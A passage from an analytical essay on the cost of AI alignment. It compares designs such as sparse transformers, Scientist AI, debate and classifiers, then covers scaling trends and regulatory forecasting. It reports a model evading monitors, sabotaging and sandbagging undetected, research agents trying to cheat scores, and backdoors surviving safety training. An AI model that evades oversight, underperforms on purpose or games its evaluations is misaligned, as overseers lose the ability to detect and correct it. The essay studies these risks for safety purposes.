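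If the developer instead spent that extra computing on longer reasoning by the large model, the large model would do slightly better than the small one. OpenAI describes this loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as much larger. It trained each model only once, and one of them was far from the trend. The capability tests were in mathematics, science and coding, close to what the models had trained on. OpenAI also leaves out waiting time, which could matter more than computing to a customer who wants an answer immediately.

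Reinforcement learning did not noticeably make the reasoning harder to monitor in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined. Developers may therefore currently be getting a useful amount of readability without giving anything up for it. OpenAI also found that it could learn more by asking the model follow-up questions about a finished answer, which takes extra computation only when someone has a reason to ask.

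All of OpenAI's models reasoned in text, so these experiments can't show what a developer would lose by refusing to switch to a more efficient but unreadable form of reasoning.

### Models that are readable inside

A model's written reasoning can omit what led to its answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the internal calculations themselves understandable. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and its weights are the parameters that connect parts of the network. An ordinary, "dense" model uses almost all of its weights, which makes any single calculation very hard to trace.

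After each training step, the OpenAI researchers kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model has to do each task through a small circuit. One model used 12 components and nine connections to decide whether a piece of Python text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Across 20 simple programming tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can often explain single non-zero weights in these models, but rarely in dense ones.

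Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. By Leike's formula, that is a tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. At these ratios, the $2,400 worth of agents that the median OpenAI researcher uses each day would cost between $240,000 and $2.4 million.

A model with so few non-zero weights is still expensive, mainly because AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Non-zero weights scattered at random don't form solid blocks, so the software must either multiply huge numbers of zeros on the fast circuits or pick out the non-zero weights on the slow ones.

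Training also takes extra computation. Any zero weight might need to become non-zero at the next step, so the software keeps calculating updates for all the weights, including those it will throw away.

The range of 100 to 1,000 is a round estimate from small models, and nobody has tested it at commercial scale. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for better training methods and software, but a tenfold improvement at the low end of the range would still leave a tax of 900%. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring between arbitrary points.

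They see more promise in using sparse models as research tools. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned translations between the two. They could then change something understandable in the sparse model, such as its record of which quotation mark opened the text, and produce the matching change in the dense one. A developer who used this only to study a narrow behaviour such as deception would pay for the research once. If the study used 1% of the training budget, it would add 1% to development costs and nothing to the price of each answer.

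Either way, the money pays for understanding the model, and someone still has to use that understanding to find and fix a misaligned goal. Even at this scale, some circuits were hard to follow. The circuit that counts nested brackets used only six channels, but those channels had 283 connections to the rest of the model.

### Scientist AI

Another way to avoid misaligned goals is to build an AI that has no goals in the world at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which explains and predicts events but doesn't act. One part generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by combining what the theories predict, roughly according to

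$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{theory})\, P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data})$$

Suppose someone asks whether an action will cause serious harm. The risk is 1% under a theory with a 90% chance of being right, and 40% under a rival theory with a 10% chance. The combined risk is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.4$, or about 5%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 1% and might approve an action it should have stopped.

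Real questions involve far too many theories to add up. Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the sum, and they argue that more computing would bring the approximation closer to the correct result. They see this as an advantage over current systems, which may become more deceptive with more training. But it also means that a developer who uses less computing gets less reliable warnings, so the tax depends on how accurate the answers have to be.

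The three proposed uses of Scientist AI would have different costs. As an assistant to human scientists, it might cost no more to run than other large models, but people would have to carry out its suggestions. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance of harm from each action that an AI agent proposes and block the ones that are too risky, which would add to the cost of running the agent. If each check took as much computing as the agent used to choose the action, checking every action would add 100% to that computing, and checking only the riskiest 5% would add 5%. Anthropic made its classifiers cheap to run through the same kind of selection. The guardrail's task is harder, though, because it must predict the consequences of an unfamiliar plan, and a very small model may not be able to do that.

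The third use is research on building smarter AI safely. The main cost here would probably be delay, because companies that build agents can start from models and training methods they already have, while Scientist AI requires new ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that generating hypotheses and designing experiments doesn't require human-like agency, so Scientist AI should still provide much of the benefit of AI. Their argument is about what the design could do, and their summary of the plan doesn't estimate its cost.

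### AI with a proof of safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should provide mathematical guarantees of safety instead of relying on tests. This approach requires a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

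Engineers designing an AI to run a data centre's cooling could write equations for the flow of heat and specify that no room may exceed 30°C. They could then try to prove that the controller never breaks this rule. Most of the work would come before anyone used the system, and a controller proved to follow the rule might need no extra computing. If the AI kept producing new plans that each needed a proof, the work of proving them would continue while the system ran.

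Nobody knows how to write the equations for an AI that advises a company on strategy. The world model would have to cover customers, rivals and employees, and the specification would have to define harm to all of them. A proof also holds only as far as the world model is accurate, so a developer who simplifies the model to save money weakens the guarantee. The effort the framework requires depends on the system, and could range from modest engineering work to something nobody can do. Developers would probably apply it first to narrow systems in well-understood settings.

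### Amplification and debate

Some designs are meant to keep the AI general-purpose while improving the human supervision it learns from. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving each to a copy of the current model. Developers then train the model to give the person's final answer directly, and repeat this with the improved model. In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, a person chooses the winner, and training rewards the copy that won.

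Amplification requires extra human work and computing mainly during training. If each example takes five answers from the model and 20 minutes of a person's time, 10,000 examples take 50,000 model answers and about 3,300 hours of work. The finished model can then answer directly, using about the usual amount of computing. Debate can follow the same pattern if developers use it only for training. If they want a debate about every important answer, six speeches, each as long as the answer, would add 600% to the computing needed for that answer.

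These figures are only examples. Hubinger's 2020 overview of 11 proposals assesses competitiveness in words, and its assessments are mostly conditional. Imitative amplification at best approximates an enormous tree of people who consult one another, so its performance depends on whether such a tree could do the task. Tasks that people can't divide into smaller pieces would be a problem. Debate's performance depends largely on whether human judges can follow the arguments about very hard questions. A model could also learn to give good answers while having the wrong goals, so Hubinger combined both methods with tools for inspecting the model's internals, which add to the alignment tax.

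Kokotajlo was more definite in the same year, though he called his comments "hot takes". He guessed that developers could build amplified systems fairly early, but that these would do worse on cost and performance. He thought how much each weakness mattered would depend on how AI develops. If the first sufficiently capable system improves itself so quickly that its owner gains control of the future, a rival that is twice as capable and half the price loses if it arrives 100 days later. Amplification could do well in that race, since the leading project could probably attract enough investment to cover the extra cost. If billions of AI agents compete over several decades instead, arriving early matters little and the extra cost would be a serious handicap.

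Both assessments predate commercial chatbots and reasoning models. They help identify what would make these methods expensive, but a developer today can't use them to estimate whether the tax would be 20% or 2,000%.

### Could narrow or non-agentic systems win enough of the market?

Neither Scientist AI nor a provably safe cooling controller would do all the work that a general agent could. Hubinger's overview includes two more systems with this limitation. In microscope AI, researchers train a model to predict data and then study its internals for knowledge that people can act on. STEM AI would work only on science and engineering and learn as little as possible about people. Hubinger thought both could be very useful for research but could not fill many of the roles that organisations want AI for.

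A safe adviser could provide most of the benefit of an agent and still lose customers to it. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours. With an advisory AI, the person needs two hours to carry out its suggestions, and with an agent, 12 minutes to check the result. The adviser saves 8 hours and the agent 9.8, so the adviser provides 82% of the agent's benefit. But at $50 an hour, the remaining human work costs $100 with the adviser and $10 with the agent. A company that does the job thousands of times will prefer the agent unless it expects the agent to make expensive mistakes. By Carlsmith's standard, a world that used only advisers could still have the main benefits of AI, but companies in it would have a strong reason to switch to agents.

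The gap is much smaller where acting is slow for other reasons. If a laboratory experiment takes six months, an AI that could order the materials by itself would save perhaps a few hours. Drug research, materials science and weather forecasting therefore look like good markets for systems that only predict and explain. Programming looks less suitable for them, because an agent can write, run and correct a program in minutes. OpenAI's own researchers use agents heavily, which suggests that demand for autonomy in programming is already strong.

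Kokotajlo thought that AI designed to avoid large effects on the world could compete well in an ordinary economy that changes gradually. But he thought it would be a poor adviser to a government in a struggle for power, where advice is useless unless it changes something important.

Narrow and non-agentic systems could therefore be profitable without removing the danger. A company that succeeded with such a system in drug research wouldn't stop another from selling agents to write software, and the risk comes from the agents. To make agents commercially pointless, non-agentic systems would have to be good enough at nearly all valuable work, which seems unlikely. Bengio and colleagues allow for this, since they propose the guardrail partly for a society that builds agents despite the risks. A guardrail can help without taking customers away from agents, as long as it is cheap enough that the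 companies selling them will use it.

### The designs compared

| Design | Kind of cost | Size | Quality of evidence | What the cost buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Inference compute and over-refusal | 23.7% more computing, 0.38 points more refusals | Measured by Anthropic on its own product | Protection against misuse in chemical weapons |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 | Inference compute and over-refusal | 3.5% of the older system's computing (probably under 1% of the model's), 0.05% of requests refused | Measured by Anthropic, except for the conversion to under 1% | Stronger protection against misuse in several kinds of weapons |
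| MONA | Lost performance, overseers' time | No overall figure | Small experiments and argument by Farquhar and colleagues | Less incentive for long plans that overseers don't understand |
| More readable reasoning | Inference compute or a loss of capability | Capability loss described as small | Measured by OpenAI, with one training run per model | Better chance of noticing misbehaviour |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Computing for training and use | 100 to 1,000 times as much | Estimate by Gao and colleagues from small models | Circuits about 16 times smaller |
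| Scientist AI | Computing, delay, loss of autonomy | No figure | Argument by Bengio and colleagues | Predictions and risk estimates from a system without goals |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Development work, loss of generality | No figure | Argument | A proof that holds if the world model is accurate |
| Amplification | Human time, training compute, lost performance | No figure | Guess by Kokotajlo, conditional verdict by Hubinger | Supervision of work that is too hard for one person |
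| Debate | Human time, computing, lost performance | No figure | Conditional verdict by Hubinger | Help for people in judging difficult answers |

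## Does the tax grow or shrink as AI becomes more capable?

Anthropic cut the computing power its classifiers use by a factor of almost 30 in about a year. If the whole alignment tax fell at that rate, developers could wait until it was small enough to accept. But a more capable model may need safeguards that a weaker one didn't, which would add to the tax.

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses one kind of curve to describe both a tax that grows with capability and one that shrinks. The curve, called a safety tax function, shows how much safety investment is needed to avert the danger at each level of capability, relative to the investment in capability.

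Engineers solve some safety problems once. After people learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Other problems need continual work, such as computer security, where each advance in computing gives attackers new openings. Most problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message, solved a major problem but still make every message slightly less efficient. Even in computer security, individual flaws often have permanent fixes.

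Cotton-Barratt measures capability and safety by the total resources spent on each, so that he can divide one by the other. Here is an invented example:

| Total spent on capability | Safety spending needed | Tax | Safety spending at a steady 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 500 |

A developer that always spent 5% would have enough at the first and last levels, but only half of what it needed at the middle one. Always spending 10% would be enough at all three levels, but twice as much as necessary at the last.

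Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to have a peak like this one. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because nothing important is left to discover. In between, developers pay for both precautions and research into which ones work. He allows for exceptions, such as a technology with several peaks, or one with no peak because researchers finished the safety work early.

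### What makes a peak hard to pay for

Cotton-Barratt lists four features of the curve that affect how hard it is for developers to coordinate, ordered by his guess at their importance.

The first is how high the tax gets at its peak, because a low average doesn't help a developer who can't afford the most expensive stage. Developers could probably manage if safety never cost more than 0.1% of their spending on capability. They would need extraordinary cooperation if it cost 1,000 times their spending on capability.

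The second is how suddenly the peak arrives. If the tax in the example above were still 1% when capability spending reached 900, the developer would have spent 9 on safety and would need to spend another 91 by the time capability spending reached 1,000. During that period it would have to spend almost as much on safety as on capability, and it might not have enough trained staff. If a breakthrough made the system much more capable overnight, nearly all new work might have to go to safety for a while.

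The third factor is how long the tax lasts, because people may accept a high tax once but not indefinitely. If the tax stayed at 10% until capability spending reached 10,000, safety spending would be 1,000 instead of 500.

The last is the level where the tax settles. Even a small permanent tax gives less careful rivals an advantage for as long as competition lasts. Christiano's criterion, that alignment's share of resources should approach zero, concerns only this final level. A method could meet it even if its tax first peaked at a level nobody would accept.

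The tax needed also depends on how much risk people accept. In a hypothetical case, a 5% tax might reduce the chance of catastrophe to 10%, and a 20% tax might reduce it to 1%. For a well-understood technology, a little more redundancy may be enough to meet a stricter safety standard. Nobody knows how hard AI alignment is, so the tax needed could differ greatly between levels of risk.

The model leaves out time, though some safety work can start only when a sufficiently capable system exists, and some takes years regardless of funding. The model's totals also combine research, which developers pay for once, with precautions they pay for whenever they run a system. The same technology could therefore have different curves depending on how widely people used it.

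### Is mild superintelligence the most expensive stage?

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, guesses that the safety tax for AI will peak at mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI is somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. He counts only the safety work needed to prevent an existential catastrophe, and he says he isn't very confident.

He expects the tax to be low for the first AGI because a system about as smart as people would find it hard to cause such a catastrophe. It would have trouble building its own base of power. To do leading AI research independently, it would need enormous computing power and would have to hide what amounted to a large organisation. It could try to steer research from inside an AI company, but the company would be watching for such attempts and would control the hardware.

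Recent evidence weakens this part of the argument, because AI systems don't reach human level at everything at once. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, its model GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Such a model might be able to steal computing power before it could plan better than people. OpenAI also found that when it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being noticed. Companies may therefore be worse at detecting sabotage than Cotton-Barratt assumed. An operation on the scale of an AI company would still be hard to hide, so the tax may start to rise earlier than he expected but not peak at that point.

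He expects the tax to fall again before strong superintelligence. He argues that some ways of building a mind must produce safe and useful thinking, and that researchers should eventually find designs that need little oversight. By then, moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the general theory. He accepts that a new kind of AI could make some of this knowledge obsolete.

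Even if a safe design exists, developers may not find it in time. People can rely on theory from moderately superintelligent systems only if those systems are already trustworthy, so the later fall in the tax depends largely on developers having made those systems safe when the tax was highest.

His argument about the middle period is stronger. At some point AI will probably do most research on both capability and safety, but it may become good at one much earlier than the other. Suppose capability work costs $100 and the safety work it requires costs $10, so the tax is 10%. If AI makes capability work ten times cheaper but safety work only twice as cheap, the costs fall to $10 and $5, and the tax rises to 50%. If the reverse happens, the costs fall to $50 and $1, and the tax drops to 2%.

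Cotton-Barratt thinks the first case is more likely than the second because capability is easier to score. A training program can check whether code runs, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a new design will stay safe. He also thinks safety research needs more philosophical skill, and expects strong superintelligences to have that skill.

The commenter Will Aldred doubted that last step. He gave a 30–40% chance that a superintelligence aligned with its users' intentions would have enough philosophical skill by default to avoid causing an existential catastrophe. He pointed out that OpenAI's o1 had improved much more at calculus and chemistry than at writing, where no answer is clearly correct. Cotton-Barratt replied that his argument needed only a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about factual questions that nobody can yet test directly, such as whether an AI would eventually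 do something its users regarded as terrible. Developers could train this skill on artificial problems whose answers they already knew.

The reply is plausible, but it assumes that skill on artificial problems carries over to real ones. If it doesn't, safety research could lag behind for much longer, and the tax could stay near its peak. Cotton-Barratt also argues that countries will find it easier to cooperate when the danger is clearer, but this affects who bears the tax, not how large it is.

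### Paying for every generation or only once

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike considers what developers could afford if AI systems did the alignment research themselves. In his first case, every new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. Without any tax, the computing for this work would cost 1% of what it costs to develop the new generation. But the research systems have to be aligned too, and Leike supposes that this adds 1,000% to their computing, so that they need 11 times as much:

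$$1\% \times (1 + 10) = 11\%$$

A large percentage can be affordable if it applies to a small part of the budget. If the amount of alignment work stayed fixed and the next generation cost ten times as much to develop, alignment's share of the cost would fall from 11% to 1.1%. Leike found that most of InstructGPT's alignment cost didn't depend on the size of the model, although a company with a bigger model has reason to hire a bigger alignment team.

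The danger is that the tax on the research systems themselves keeps rising. If it went from 1,000% to 2,000% and then 4,000%, the same work would take 11%, 21% and 41% of the development budget. Leike therefore adds the condition that each generation's tax not be much higher than the previous generation's.

In his second case, researchers need to find only one solution that works at every level of capability. The total cost of finding it, including the tax, is $X$, and the most humanity could raise before it is too late is $Y$. The project succeeds only if $Y > X$. Suppose $Y$ is \$500 billion. If the research would cost \$10 billion without the tax, a 1,000% tax brings the total to \$110 billion, which is wasteful but affordable. If it would cost \$50 billion, the same tax brings the total to \$550 billion, and the project fails.

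Researchers don't know which case applies to AI. Nobody has shown that any current method works at every level of capability, so for now developers are in the first case. The important question for them is how the tax changes from one generation to the next.

### Early evidence from larger models

The first measurements were encouraging. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al.) compared models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Each model received a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt made small models much worse at writing Python code, perhaps by confusing them, but made the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better at it. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that didn't depend much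 on model size. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger alignment methods could still be costly for large models.

A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried one of those stronger methods in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The training made their smaller models do worse on a wide variety of tests, which they called "severe 'alignment taxes'". The two largest models, again with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better than before when prompts contained only the question, and about as well as before when prompts also included worked examples.

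Bai and colleagues also studied the preference models that score answers during this training. When they gave harmlessness ten times more weight in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a preference model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Large models seem better at learning when to apply each standard. They also suspected that large models forget less when they learn something new. Young's geometric model predicts a similar effect.

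The comparison was somewhat unfair to the small models, because most of the conversations that people rated came from models with 52 billion parameters and so resembled what the largest model would write. The bonus for large models also looks smaller against a better baseline. Feedback training helped the 52-billion-parameter coding model solve more problems, but the original model did slightly better still when its prompt included a few examples.

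Large models can also lose performance when the training is crude. The reasoning model that lost 31 points after DirectRefusal had 32 billion parameters, which made it larger than one of the two models that improved in the 2022 experiments. The performance tax is probably lower for larger models when developers use the same gentle method on models of every size. But these early tests compared small and large models when people could still judge most of their answers.

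### Measuring the trend for each risk

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* replaces the general question with a separate one for each risk. For a model of size $N$, let $B_r$ be the training data or computing needed to bring risk $r$ down to a fixed level. The paper assumes that

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

and compares this burden with a budget that grows in proportion to $N$. If the exponent $\alpha_r$ is below 1, alignment takes a shrinking share of the budget. If it is above 1, the share grows.

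In published data on small text classifiers, the computing needed to keep the success rate of attacks at or below 10% grew with model size raised to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computing for protection, so protection's share of the budget would fall by 60%. Experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters gave exponents of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting harmful preferences in the models' answers. For sycophancy, meaning answers tailored to what users want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, but the data were too uncertain to establish whether the true exponent was below 1.

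The researchers also planted a backdoor, a hidden phrase that made a model misbehave. If they knew the phrase, they could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples. When they trained the models on safety without using the phrase, the backdoor survived in four of the five model sizes. A failure that developers can identify may take little training to fix, even in a large model, but if they can't identify it, they may have no working fix and so no alignment tax to measure.

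Even the exponents below 1 don't guarantee that the total tax will keep falling. Suppose a small model has a budget of 100 units and needs 10 units of alignment work, nine for a risk whose exponent is 0.5 and one for a risk whose exponent is 1.5.

| Size of model | Budget | Easier risk | Harder risk | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 28 | 32 | 6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 11% |

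A developer who tested only the first two sizes would conclude that the tax was falling. The Qwen results contain a hint of this problem, since the trends for false answers and harmful preferences became steeper in the larger models, with exponents approaching 1.

In these equations the total share can fall and then rise, but it can't follow the path Cotton-Barratt expects, which is to rise to a peak and then fall. Both can be right because the exponents describe current methods, and researchers would have to invent better ones to get past a peak. The paper makes no claim about the most advanced commercial models, and most of its evidence comes from simple tests with two possible answers.

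Earlier studies summarised in the paper also had mixed results. Larger models were often more sycophantic, and safety training was least effective at removing planted backdoors from the largest ones. But larger models were better at judging how likely their answers were to be correct. In one comparison of Llama models using a highly accurate lie detector, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

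### Automated alignment research

More capable AI can lower the tax by doing alignment research cheaply. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with very little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) considers whether AI could speed up alignment research enough to keep pace with advances in capability.

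The most extensive test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner published in August. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to mitigate ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods and tried them on open models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt could use about half an hour on one processor. The agents could see their scores but not the test questions, and they couldn't copy answers from a more capable model.

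For all ten failures, the agents found a method that also worked on a test they had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The best of so many attempts is also more likely to owe part of its score to luck.

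The development tax for this kind of work could still fall a long way, because agents are much cheaper than people. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the computing for their experiments, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

The performance tax didn't disappear. Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but scores on a test of following precise instructions fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the loss was clearly larger than chance could explain, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. With no real loss, ten independent runs would all show a decline only about once in 1,000 times. These runs were not fully independent, because they shared test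 questions and some shared a model, but a consistent small loss seems much more likely than bad luck.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual process. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which contained about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the finished commercial model. Anthropic calls the new method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

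That ratio probably overstates the saving. Sonnet 5 chose its data by their effect on the audit that also produced the final score, while Anthropic's normal training presumably has to address many problems the audit doesn't cover. The last few points of the audit score may also take the most resources to gain. The two models were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether an AI could align a much more capable successor.

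Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to slow this work down. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only when a model works independently for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see one failure. Capability researchers may get feedback sooner, which is the kind of imbalance that produces Cotton-Barratt's peak.

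### When reasoning becomes harder to monitor

In 2025, OpenAI found that two large training runs didn't noticeably reduce its ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as reporting a "substantial decrease" in that ability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with earlier models. OpenAI says Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to write anything incriminating. When instructed to evade the company's monitors, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary text, so the model may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning.

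Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. The tests where Astra evaded monitors were also artificial, since OpenAI had told it to try to evade them. But if the monitors in the simulation relied on the models' written reasoning, some of the improvement could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to see.

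A less readable model raises the alignment tax if a developer wants to be as confident in it as in the previous one, because the same monitor catches less and the developer has to add other checks. OpenAI has begun monitoring for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost". It also says it needs ways of checking alignment that don't rely on written reasoning. It hasn't published the extra compute as a percentage, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the tax rose.

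Astra may be harder to monitor partly because of its design. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more reasoning without writing it down. The safety experts in the article didn't claim that this was necessarily the reason, but they worried that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo wanted OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

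If the technique is as efficient as reported, each improvement to it will raise the tax on readable reasoning, even if the tax on safety training falls to zero.

Astra is one sign that better performance and easier oversight can conflict, and teams of AI agents are another. Anthropic reports that these teams found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A developer could avoid this problem by using one agent at a time, but would lose the extra performance.

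### Work that people can't assess

Human feedback worked for InstructGPT because ordinary people could tell which of two answers was more useful. As AI takes on longer jobs, each judgement requires more work. If a person can compare two short answers in five minutes, 10,000 comparisons take about 830 hours. If comparing two engineering designs takes an expert a full day, 10,000 of those comparisons take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work.

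Paying experts for more hours helps only if they can eventually reach the right answer. When nobody can tell which design has the hidden flaw, training on human preferences rewards the one that looks better. Leike expected this problem to stop OpenAI from reducing the delay tax further by reusing its data and code. He wrote that once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need AI systems to help evaluate it.

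Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they chose only failures that already had a test. They note that an automated researcher could be dangerous on work without one, since people might approve its mistakes. Even with tests, their monitor caught agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by luck. None of the reported results came from those 39 attempts.

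AI help could still make evaluation much cheaper. At the prices in that study, an eight-hour day of expert checking costs $1,200. If an AI did seven of those hours and a person did the last, the cost would fall to $178. But the developer would get the same level of safety only if the person could tell in one hour whether to trust the AI's work.

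## Did safety become cheaper in other industries?

AI developers have only a few years of data on what alignment costs. Regulators have been forecasting the cost of other kinds of safety since the 1970s, and researchers have compared some of those forecasts with what companies later spent.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, most of them American rules on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. In an earlier version with 25 rules (1999), they counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within 25% of it or within the forecast's own error range. They used only regulators' forecasts, since companies that oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost.

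The result is less encouraging for unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. For rules from the two main federal agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), forecasts of unit cost were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules removed less pollution than regulators expected. After a 1976 rule on coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, companies spent far less than OSHA had forecast, mainly because they didn't fully comply. Similarly, an AI developer that skips half of its planned safety testing would spend less than it budgeted without lowering the alignment tax.

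### Vinyl chloride, cotton dust and lead

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report for the US Congress, followed eight OSHA rules. Five of them show how differently a forecast can go wrong:

| Rule | Actual spending as a share of the forecast | Did workplaces meet the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride in plastics plants (1974) | 23–28% | Yes, within 18 months |
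| Cotton dust in textile mills (1978) | 30% | Yes |
| Lead in smelters that recycle batteries (1978) | At most 13% by early 1994 | Mostly not |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals (1984) | Somewhat over 100% | Yes, and many went further |
| Formaldehyde in metal foundries (1987) | About 50% | Mostly |

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride gas. OSHA cut the permitted exposure to the gas from 500 parts per million to 1, although its own consultant and the industry both argued that this was infeasible. The consultant estimated the total cost at about $1 billion, and OSHA allowed up to seven years for the work. Plants met the limit in 18 months and spent $228–278 million. They mostly used ordinary measures, such as sealing leaks and improving ventilation, but within a year a company had also commercialised a "stripping" process that reduced potential exposure and improved PVC resin production.

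OSHA forecast that controlling cotton dust would cost textile companies $280.3 million a year, but they spent $82.8 million. OSHA had assumed that mills would add enclosures and ventilation to their old machines. Many mills bought or rebuilt machines instead, because foreign competition was forcing them to modernise anyway, and the modern equipment was faster and less dusty. The share of workers with crippling lung disease fell from 20% to about 1%. It would be wrong to count most of the money spent on these machines as a cost of safety, since higher productivity helped to pay for them.

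Of the five rules, the lead rule had the lowest spending relative to its forecast and was the least successful. OSHA expected new smelting technology to make the limit affordable. The only US smelter of its kind that used one of the new processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process was still "on the horizon" in 1995. The price of lead also collapsed, which left companies with little money for new equipment. They relied on respirators, protective clothing and washing. Lead levels in workers' blood fell markedly, partly because other rules had reduced lead in the wider environment, but lead levels in the air at most plants still exceeded even the old limit. A forecast of the alignment tax could fail in the same way if it relies on a method that nobody has made to work yet.

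### Why the forecasts were often too high

OSHA had to be able to show, in court if necessary, that a rule was feasible, so it based its estimates on existing equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the agency paid little attention to new technology, which often turned out to be cheaper.

Harrington and colleagues also found that companies sometimes adapted in ways regulators hadn't considered. In 1986, nobody could make HFC-134a, a coolant that doesn't destroy the ozone layer, commercially. From 1991, most new American cars with air conditioning used it. In another case, officials estimated that a limit on a chemical in beef would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers took precautions once the limit was in force, and only three cows had to be destroyed.

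Some forecasts that turned out too high were probably about right when regulators made them. If industry protests delay a rule for several years, companies can use the time to find a cheaper method, so complying costs less than it might have if the rule had taken effect immediately. A forecast of the alignment tax could similarly be accurate for a developer that must align its system next month and much too high for one with two years' notice.

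The remaining explanations are mostly about procedure. Agencies often softened rules at the last minute without recalculating the cost. Some estimated the highest plausible cost instead of the average. Companies also complained when an estimate was too low, but nobody had as strong a reason to complain when it was too high.

### The dispute over bias

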